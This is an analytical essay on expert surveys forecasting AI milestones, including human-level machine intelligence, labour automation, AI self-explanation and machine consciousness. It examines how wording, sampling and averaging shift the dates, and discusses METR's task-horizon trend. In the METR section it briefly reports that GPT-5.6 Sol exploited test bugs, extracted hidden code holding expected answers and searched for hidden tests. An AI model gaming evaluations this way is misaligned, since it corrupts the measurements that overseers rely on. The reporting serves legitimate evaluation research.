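Respondents also considered eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043. For one of these, that the systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions", the median answer rose to an even chance (40 to 60 per cent). Part of the rise could come from a difference between the questions rather than from expected progress. The question for 2028 was about typical systems, while the question for 2043 was about "at least some" of the best ones, which is easier to satisfy.

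The answers suggest that researchers in 2023 thought true self-explanation was unlikely to be typical by 2028 and about as likely as not to exist somewhere by 2043. They don't establish 2043 as the year when researchers' estimates reach even odds, because AI Impacts chose that year and didn't ask respondents to name one in either question. The same people might have given even odds for 2035 if asked about that year instead.

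The other traits included alignment, predictability, self-direction and how easily users could get round a system's safeguards. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median below an even chance. Opinion was divided throughout, and no more than 55 per cent of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait. The low figure for seeking power says little about when systems will have situational awareness. A system that seeks power needs some grasp of its position, but a system could know exactly what and where it is without wanting power.

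One of the survey's 39 tasks also concerned explanation. For any computer game that a machine plays well, a system would have to explain the machine's moves in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Researchers in 2023 gave this an even chance of being feasible within ten years, where "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A fluent but false explanation could pass this test if a layman found it concise and complete. The system that explains the moves need not be the one that played them, so a pass would not demonstrate self-reflection.

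Cybernews asked about AI that speeds up its own research and development with little human help, which also sounds like self-reflection. In Playtech's report, 26.2 per cent of the researchers said this already existed and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. A system might do this by writing better training code, which doesn't require it to report anything about its own reasoning.

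### Machines with experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI venues and of a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. The questionnaire's definition of subjective experience covered both perceptions, such as seeing and hearing, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain.

Some respondents gave the probability that AI systems would have subjective experience by each of several dates. Their median answers were 1 per cent at the time of the survey, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. Others gave the years in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and their median answers were 2030, 2050 and 2100. The medians for 2100 therefore differ, at 70 per cent in the first group and 90 per cent in the second. The second group could not answer "never" to this question, which may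 have made their dates earlier.

A separate question covered the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. The median researcher put it at 10 per cent, but the mean was 29 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave "never" a very high probability, which the median alone does not show.

The public gave similar answers. The median adult put the chance at 5 per cent for 2024, 30 per cent for 2034 and 60 per cent for 2100, and also gave 2050 as the year it would reach 50 per cent. Dreksler, Caviola and their colleagues, who ran the survey, found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts, although the public gave "never" a higher median probability, 25 per cent. The similarity raises the question of how much the researchers' technical knowledge contributed to their dates. Building AI systems may teach someone very little about what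 makes a system conscious, or the public may have absorbed what experts say.

Both researchers and the public gave a median probability of 60 per cent that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience. A researcher who gives that probability and expects conscious machines in 2050 must allow a 40 per cent chance that nobody will be able to confirm it. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge or therapist, or to write a complex book, but there was no capability on the survey's list that a majority of researchers thought required it. On most researchers' answers, then, a machine might do a judge's work long before it has subjective experience, or without ever having it.

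In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) put similar questions to a much smaller and more specialised group in February and March 2025. The 67 participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. Four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, which could be a simulated brain as well as an AI system. But participants had to leave out systems with a much lower capacity for welfare than a typical human, such as an artificial insect with faint sensations.

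The median participant thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of this happening was 4.5 per cent by 2025, 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. A significant number of participants lowered their estimates to account for the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent digital minds from ever appearing. Respondents to the HLMI question are asked to set such disruptions aside, so it is misleading to compare its 2042 date with the 2050 date here and conclude that conscious machines will arrive eight years after very capable ones.

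Caviola and Saad asked how likely digital minds were to come before AGI, which they defined as an AI system that at least matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5 per cent. Many participants answered at or near zero, and another cluster answered around 50 per cent. Caviola and Saad warn that participants who gave low answers may only have expected AGI very soon and been unsure about consciousness, without thinking that a digital mind requires AGI.

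The two surveys of subjective experience agree on 2050, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share an author, Lucius Caviola, and their definitions and samples differ in ways that could cancel out. Requiring something like a human capacity for welfare should make the date later, while recruiting people who already study digital minds should make it earlier. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The result also depends on the mix of specialists. For 2040, the median probability was about 50 per cent among the digital-minds researchers and among the AI research and policy experts, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion.

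Philosophers answered a related question, about AI consciousness, in the PhilPapers survey, a large poll that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* lists it among the studies in which experts doubted that present systems are conscious but thought future ones could be. This finding does not indicate how soon that might happen.

A poll by Emerj, a company that publishes research on AI in business, is closest in wording to the specimen claim. It asked 33 AI researchers by when they were 90 per cent confident that AI would be capable of "self-aware consciousness". The respondents were experienced guests from its interviews and well-known AGI researchers, and each explained their answer in one to three sentences. Emerj ended public access to the data in November 2018 and now offers them only to its research members, so readers who aren't members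 can't check dates quoted from the poll.

The answers would be hard to use in any case. "Self-aware consciousness" covers both self-reflection, which testers can examine, and subjective experience, which they can't yet. One researcher may have pictured a program that monitors its own errors, and another a machine that has subjective experiences. The 90 per cent threshold also produces much later dates than a 50 per cent threshold. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median year for subjective experience was 2050 at 50 per cent and 2100 at 90 per cent.

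### Which abilities have a date of their own

The table puts the surveys side by side. Where a survey gave no 50 per cent date, the last column has the nearest equivalent.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | Event | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | HLMI, in Müller and Bostrom's sense | About 2040–2050 |
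| AI Impacts, first round | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 or 2138 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 524 AI researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, second round | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| AI Impacts, third round | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
| The same round | October 2023 | Part of the same sample | True explanations of an AI's own decisions | Unlikely to be typical by 2028; about even for some systems in 2043 |
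| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI; FAOL | 2042; 2098 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AGI | Middle answer 2029–2031 |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | May 2024 | 582 AI researchers | Subjective experience | 2050 |
| Caviola and Saad | February–March 2025 | 67 experts in several fields | Digital minds | 2050 |
| Emerj | Before November 2018 | 33 AI researchers | "Self-aware consciousness" at 90 per cent confidence | Answers withdrawn |

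The surveys give dates for human-level performance and for subjective experience. For self-reflection, they give only the rough probabilities for 2028 and 2043, which cover only a system's explanations of its decisions. None of the dated questions mentions situational awareness or ethical reasoning, and none covers human-level understanding unless doing every task counts as understanding. If someone says that experts expect machines to reason ethically by the 2040s, the date most likely comes from a question about when machines could do human work.

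It is sometimes reasonable to use forecasts of HLMI to estimate when machines will reason well about ethics. Some of the tasks that human workers do, such as advising a hospital on whether to override a patient's wishes, require ethical reasoning, so a machine that did every task better than people would have to be good at it. If HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2042, the chance of competent ethical reasoning by then should be at least as high. But machines could reason well about ethics twenty years before they can install the wiring in a house, so the median date for ethical reasoning could be earlier than 2042.

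The respondents may not have thought this way. Their answers put the automation of every job 56 years after the automation of every task, although doing every task seems to include doing every job. People who answer like that could expect HLMI in 2042 and ethical reasoning in 2100. The instruction about jury members was also meant to exclude advantages that people have only because they are people. For the same reason, a respondent might reasonably set aside judges and priests, whose occupations are among those in which moral judgement matters most.

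The jobs that researchers expected to be among the last that machines could take over are a weak clue to what they think is hard for machines. In 2023 the most common answers were computer and mathematical occupations (91 mentions), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Legal work and social work did not make the top five. Some respondents who named doctors or managers may have had moral judgement in mind, but most researchers don't seem to have seen it as the final obstacle. Respondents may also have thought first of work like their own.

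Ines, whose curve put a 50 per cent chance on a pass in her test of self-reflection by 2046, can use the same logic to check her forecast against the latest survey. Interpolating between her figures for 2036 and 2046 gives about 40 per cent for 2042. If she accepts the researchers' 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2042, and also believes that any machine able to do every human task could pass her test, 40 per cent is too low. She could raise it to 50 or more, or reject one of the two beliefs. However, the survey's date assumes no major disruption to science. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a disruption that would prevent HLMI by 2042, the minimum falls to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, which is consistent with her forecast.

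## How question wording, sampling and averaging change the date

In 2023 AI Impacts put two very similar questions to different groups of AI researchers and got answers 69 years apart. Those asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, gave it an even chance by 2047, while those asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations, gave 2116. A survey's date can therefore move by decades without anyone changing their mind about AI. The wording, the choice of respondents and the method of combining hundreds of answers into one year can all change it.

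### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups should be alike, as *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. There were 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, too many for chance to explain the 69-year gap. The gap was even wider in the two earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. It is much smaller between the dates by which the forecasts reach 10 per cent, which in the combined 2023 forecasts were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

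*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions two differences between the questionnaires that might matter. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Adamczewski (2024) recalculated the 2023 results in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the FAOL forecast reaches 20 per cent in 2051, which implies about 17 per cent by 2047. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and it has a 50 per cent chance by 2047 without a disruption, respondents would need to see about a two-in-three chance of a disruption that prevents it, and few AI researchers can be that pessimistic.

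The other difference is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to date four occupations and then a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just answered 2120 for the hardest job they can think of can't consistently answer 2050 for all jobs. The HLMI question doesn't ask people to think of a hard case first. Even so, the FAOL answers are not very consistent. In the 2016 results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put the automation of all jobs 104 years away, but the automation of AI research, which is one of those jobs, 109 years away.

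Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 50 per cent date of 2073. There is no strong reason for equal weights, and a date between two contradictory answers may not match anyone's belief. His reason for wanting a single figure is practical, since readers who meet the survey second-hand will mostly see the earlier HLMI date. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither.

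### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also words its timing questions in two ways. In the fixed-year version, it asks how likely the event is within, for example, 10, 20 or 50 years. In the fixed-probability version, it asks how many years it will take for the event to become 10, 50 or 90 per cent likely. Both versions elicit points on a curve of probability over time, so a consistent forecaster's answers to both would fit the same curve.

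Researchers gave later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked how likely it was by a given year (fixed-year wording) than when asked when it would reach a given probability (fixed-probability wording). In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median time to a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 20 years with the fixed-probability wording. With the fixed-year wording, the median chance was only 30 per cent at 20 years and reached 50 per cent at 40 years. After AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, the 50 per cent dates were 17 and 34 years away, or 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 blends the two.

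*Forecasting AI Progress* reports the same effect in the 2019 survey, where the fixed-probability wording made timelines 57 per cent shorter. In a model that included respondents' demographics and features of the survey, the wording was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

The explanation may be that people start from a value suggested by the question and adjust too little. Someone asked to name a year might start from the present and move forward until the event seems plausible, settling on a year that is too early. Someone asked for a probability within the next ten years might start from zero and settle on a number that is too low, which makes the event look further away. This is only a guess, and it doesn't show which wording gives more accurate forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance on that in the forecasting literature, which is why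 AI Impacts averages the results from the two wordings.

The fixed-year wording alone could also produce a range like "10 to 50 years". If a survey asks about 10, 20 and 50 years, a summary of the replies will naturally mention 10 and 50, even though the survey's designers, not the experts, chose those numbers.

Misdescribing a question after the event can do as much damage as changing its wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's first white paper on its expert panel, LEAP, said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The institute had in fact asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through the difference. To adapt the example slightly, suppose an expert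 gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 85 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then answer

$$0.23 \times 0.85 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.35$$

or 35 per cent. In the other direction, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23 per cent would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5 per cent chance.

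It is hard to know how many respondents noticed. The question was three and a half pages long, and one experienced forecaster on the panel has admitted misreading it. The institute corrected its description but defended the design. It argued that it will be able to count the panel's votes in 2030, while there may be no agreement on whether progress was really rapid. titotal accepts that forecasts need scoring and suggests also asking experts for their own probability. That would have avoided the problem by adding one question. The error affects only one of the paper's 18 questions.

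### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent to an AI Impacts timing question gives three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. AI Impacts turns them into a smooth curve by choosing, from a family called gamma distributions, the curve that comes closest to the three points. If the respondent gives probability $p_k$ for year $t_k$, the chosen curve $F_i$ makes the following sum as small as possible:

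$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \left(p_k - F_i(t_k)\right)^2$$

AI Impacts then averages the curves of all $n$ respondents, year by year,

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and some of the fits are bad. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave 90 per cent for 150 years ahead but whose fitted curve gives 99.98 per cent, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1. He then replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through every point, and the combined forecast hardly changed. The family of curves seems to matter less than any other choice in the analysis.

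How the curves are combined matters more. The table uses three hypothetical forecasters who each expect a constant hazard rate, with medians 10, 20 and 100 years away. It shows how many years each forecast takes to reach three levels of probability.

| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year forecaster | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Twenty-year forecaster | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Hundred-year forecaster | 15 | 100 | 332 |
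| Average of the three curves | 3 | 23 | 175 |
| Median of the three curves | 3 | 20 | 66 |

The median of the three medians is 20 years, but the average curve reaches 50 per cent after 23. The gap is small here because most of the average curve's early probability comes from the two forecasters with the earlier dates. By the time the curve approaches 90 per cent, those two have almost no probability left to add, and the date depends almost entirely on the hundred-year forecaster. The median is unaffected by how far away the outliers are, so it gives a narrower and more confident forecast. Averaging the three medians would give 43 years, and this method would be useless in real surveys. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, with the fixed-probability wording, was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

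Average and median curves give much the same 50 per cent date for HLMI. But the average curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843 in Adamczewski's recalculation, because some respondents expected to wait for centuries or for ever. On the fitted curves, many respondents give FAOL almost no chance by 2100 and many others think it almost certain by then, so a few more people in either group could move the median a long way.

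Averaging forecasts of 1 per cent and 10 per cent gives 5.5 per cent. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1 per cent, the average falls only to 5.05 per cent, although one forecaster now thinks the event ten times less likely. An alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, responds much more strongly, falling from about 3.2 to 1.0 per cent. But it fails on the AI Impacts data, because many respondents' curves are so close to 0 or 100 per cent in a given year that a single such curve determines the result. Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience and says that he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. *Forecasting Transformative AI* also used a median method, so differences between its dates and those of AI Impacts may reflect methods as well as opinions.

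A combined curve also hides the reason for its own width. If $T$ is the year of the event, its variance under the average curve has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \text{average of } \mathrm{Var}_i(T) + \text{variance of } \mathrm{E}_i(T)$$

A combined forecast is spread out both because each expert is unsure and because the experts' expected dates differ. A hundred people who all say "some time this century" can produce much the same curve as fifty who are sure of 2035 and fifty who are sure of 2090. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that each source accounts for roughly half of the variation in its forecasts.

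Published charts can make the disagreement among experts look smaller than it is. The narrow band around AI Impacts' average curve shows the uncertainty in the average rather than how much respondents disagree, and it would shrink further if more people replied. In Adamczewski's pooled data on tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1 per cent chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60 per cent.

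### Where "never" goes

A gamma curve always climbs towards 100 per cent, so it cannot represent "never", which some respondents type as their answer. AI Impacts recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years in 2023, and as the longest wait given by any other respondent in 2022. It found that the exact number made no difference to its 2023 results. This makes sense because a curve with a median 100 million years away is effectively zero over any period of practical interest.

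Very few people seem to volunteer the answer "never". The mean answer for a 50 per cent chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was about 784,000 years. If one answer in every hundred had been "never", those answers alone would have brought the mean to a million years, so fewer than one in a hundred people can have written it. When Dreksler, Caviola and their colleagues asked AI researchers directly for the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, the mean reply was 29 per cent. Doubts about machine experience are presumably more common than doubts about automation, but part of the difference probably arises because the researchers were asked directly about "never".

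A fixed-probability question works badly for a forecaster like Ines, whose curve never reaches 90 per cent. If she leaves the 90 per cent box empty, AI Impacts discards her answer as incomplete. If she enters a distant year just to fill it, the analysis treats her as certain that the event will eventually happen.

A list of scenarios can leave out an option in the same way. The LEAP question offered slow, moderate and rapid progress, but a commenter on titotal's post objected that even the slow scenario has household robots loading dishwashers by the end of 2030. A panelist who expected less progress than that had no suitable option.

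### Who answers

About 21 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2016 replied, 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. These rates are ordinary for a large survey of specialists, but they leave the views of most researchers unknown. If the 15 per cent who replied gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, and the other 85 per cent would have given it 40 per cent on average, the average for everyone contacted would be 41.5 per cent.

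AI Impacts sensibly guarded against self-selection by paying respondents, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, and comparing random samples of people who had and hadn't replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that people in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person invited. Most such characteristics weren't significantly associated with people's HLMI dates, so these imbalances probably had little effect on the forecasts. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which is some evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey.

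Region is an exception. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. People in Asia also replied at only 84 per cent of the average rate. As a rough estimate, correcting for this would raise the Asian share of the answers from 39 to 46 per cent and make the forecast date less than a year earlier. This kind of correction isn't possible for opinions that nobody measured. For example, comparing citation counts would not reveal whether some researchers deleted the invitation because they found the whole subject silly.

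Changing the sample between surveys can also hide a change of opinion or create the appearance of one. The 2019 survey gave a 50 per cent date of 2060, almost the same as the 2016 survey's 2061. But *Forecasting AI Progress* also reports a resurvey of people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Only 49 of them answered the same wording both times, so the change may be partly noise.

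The large shift between 2022 and 2023 is better supported. AI Impacts invited authors from four additional venues in 2023, but those who had published at the two original conferences gave nearly the same HLMI date as the rest. The shift also appears when only answers to the fixed-probability wording are compared. Even the 2023 wording that produced the later date gave 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. A change between two rounds with the same questions is better evidence than the date in either round.

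The choice of participants matters more when a sample is small and specialised. Caviola and Saad's 67 participants thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle. Saad's own estimate is about 60 per cent, as he and Caviola disclose in a later commentary. If a panel shared his estimate and otherwise agreed with the participants, all its probabilities would be a third lower. The chance of digital minds by 2050 would fall from 50 to 33 per cent, and the chance that they ever exist from 73 to 49 per cent. There would then be no median year, because the panel would think it more likely than not that digital minds never exist.

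### A median of 2050 or 2063

Dreksler, Caviola and their colleagues used both kinds of question about subjective experience, so their survey shows how much can depend on the reader's arithmetic. The median AI researchers with the fixed-year wording gave 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. They didn't name a year for 50 per cent, but a reader can estimate one by assuming a constant hazard rate between the two dates. The chance that the event has not happened falls from 75 to 30 per cent over 66 years, so the yearly hazard $h$ satisfies

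$$0.75 \times (1-h)^{66} = 0.30$$

which makes $h$ about 1.4 per cent. At that rate the chance of its not having happened falls from 75 to 50 per cent in 29 years, and the median is about 2063. Researchers with the fixed-probability wording answered 2050.

Taking the mean gives different dates again. With the fixed-year wording, the mean probabilities were 34 per cent by 2034 and 61 per cent by 2100, which puts the 50 per cent point in about 2069. The mean year that researchers named for a 50 per cent chance was 2101. Someone could therefore quote 2050, 2063, 2069 or 2101 from this survey as the year researchers expect.

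In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and found no significant difference between the two wordings in people's median dates (p = 0.88), so the 13-year gap doesn't show that the wording moved opinion by that much. Their test compares the fitted medians of individuals, while the 2063 above comes from joining two group medians with an assumed hazard, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. The same respondents gave 1 per cent for 2024, so their hazard over the first ten years was about 2.7 per cent a year. If it stayed there until 2044 and then dropped to about 1.1 per cent, the curve would still pass through 70 per cent in 2100, but its median would be about 2055.

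The difference between the two sets of answers also changes direction over time. Interpolating between the fixed-probability answers gives about 20 per cent by 2034, below the 25 per cent from the other wording, but for 2100 they give 90 per cent against 70. A test of medians can easily miss a difference that reverses in this way. The missing "never" option may explain part of the gap at 2100. AI Impacts, with several times as many respondents and different fixed years, found a clear effect of wording on HLMI dates, so the result for subjective experience doesn't show that wording has no effect in general.

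### How much probability falls within "10 to 50 years"

Caviola and Saad asked about five dates, which is enough to check the specimen claim's range against a real set of answers. The median probabilities that a digital mind would exist were 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Counted from 2025, when the participants answered, "10 to 50 years" runs from 2035 to 2075. With a constant hazard between neighbouring dates, the chance that no digital mind exists by 2035 is

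$$\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.60} \approx 0.69$$

and by 2075 it is

$$\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.35} \approx 0.42$$

About 31 per cent of the probability therefore falls before 2035, 27 per cent between 2035 and 2075, and 42 per cent later or never. Interpolating linearly between the dates changes none of these figures by more than a percentage point. "Experts expect digital minds in 10 to 50 years" would be a misleading summary of the survey, even though its median is 2050, because that period holds less than a third of the probability and slightly more falls before it.

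The median chance of a digital mind ever existing was 73 per cent, so the 42 per cent chance that none exists by 2075 is made up of about 27 points for "never" and 15 for the years after 2075. Assuming that digital minds will eventually exist lowers the halfway point from 50 per cent to 36.5 per cent, half of 73, and moves the date from 2050 to about 2038.

The curve also flattens. Its hazard, the chance of the event in a given year if it has not yet happened, falls from about 3 per cent a year in the 2030s to 0.7 per cent after 2050. Caviola and Saad connect this pattern with short to medium timelines for AI in general. A participant who expects the next twenty years to be decisive would reasonably assign less probability to the decades after them.

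All these calculations treat the medians for different dates as if one person had given them, though there may be no such person. Suppose three forecasters give 30, 5 and 40 per cent by 2035 and, in the same order, 40, 90 and 60 per cent by 2075. The medians are 30 and 60 per cent, a pair that none of the three gave, and the difference between them is 30 points. But the forecasters' own probabilities for the years between are 10, 85 and 20 per cent, and the median of those is 20. The 27 per cent for digital minds could be too high or too low for the same reason. The median probability for a period has to be found by calculating each participant's probability for that period first and then taking the median.

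## The reasons experts give for short, long and open-ended horizons

To know when to revise a forecast, a reader needs the argument behind it, because experts can give the same date for different reasons. For example, two experts might both answer 2045, one by extending a trend line and the other because she expects a slow search for an idea that nobody has had yet. If the trend flattens next year, only the first expert has to change her date.

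Experts with short horizons mostly point to measured trends and to AI's growing role in AI research. Those with long horizons think present systems lack something, such as lasting memory or a body. Others give no date because they doubt that computation alone can produce understanding or experience. Few of these experts had self-reflection, situational awareness or ethical reasoning in mind, so their arguments usually need a further premise to apply to those abilities.

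### The length of task a system can complete

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts every task six times. If a task takes a human expert time t, METR models the system's chance of success with a logistic curve, which can be written as

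$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50 per cent time horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person. Its chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

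Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in round numbers.

| System | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Lee's figure for GPT-5 is higher than the one above, probably because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models in January on a larger set of tasks.

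*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 it doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If it keeps doubling every d months, then m months from now it will be

$$H(m) = H_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

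A working month is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings above 12 hours. Systems would reach it around May 2027 if the doubling time is four months, and about a year later if it is seven. This is the simplest form of the argument for short horizons, and anyone can check it within two years.

The starting point is less certain than it appears in the table. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, a true value of 66 hours would put the working month in July 2026, and a true value of 5 hours would put it in October 2027. The uncertainty about this one system shifts the date by more than the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time. METR had too few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so it couldn't find the upper limit. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned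 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures, counted them as successes or excluded them.

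### From programming to judgment

Even a perfect measurement of these tasks wouldn't show how far the trend extends to other work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, objects in *The latest AI scaling graph* to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. In 2025 he and his co-author ridiculed a prediction that AI would soon do most messy one-hour tasks, arguing that systems still couldn't be trusted to circle each r in "strawberry", which takes a person a few seconds. If machines fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones, a horizon in hours averages over differences that matter to anyone forecasting a particular ability.

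METR's reply is partly empirical. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a rougher version of the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If one ability has a horizon a hundred times shorter than programming and doubles at the same speed, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. A forecaster who expects these abilities soon can accept that delay. The argument fails only for abilities that aren't on an exponential trend, or whose trend nobody can measure.

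Ethical reasoning may be one of them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Every task in the original set had to have a checkable answer, and the question of whether a hospital should override a patient's wishes doesn't have one. Checkable answers also matter in training, because developers improve systems at programming and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can verify. This is much harder where people disagree about what a good answer is.

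*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026. METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task is the closest in METR's work to a test of ethical reasoning, and the result is a reason not to use the programming trend to predict when models will reason well about ethics. But it covers one task at one time, so it can't show whether the gap is closing.

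Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives evidence that the curve overstates progress in programming and research too. It compares the curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that real research tasks are messier and that AI completes much shorter ones than the extrapolations predict. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, would imply. The data come from only two companies and a few months, and people may hand harder work to a system as it improves, which would hide some of its progress. But the data do cover the kind of work the forecasts are about.

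Linking longer task horizons to self-reflection requires a different premise. One possible premise is that a system can't finish a twelve-hour task without noticing its own mistakes, so longer horizons imply better self-monitoring. This is plausible, but programming tools report many mistakes automatically, and a system that reads an error message learns about its code rather than about itself. Task horizons are somewhat more closely linked to situational awareness. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for hidden tests, which suggests that it treated its task as something that would be scored.

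### AI that speeds up AI research

The stronger argument for short horizons is that the trend will steepen. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the mechanism, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design their own successors. If a model does much of the coding and experimentation behind its successor, the successor arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the model after that.

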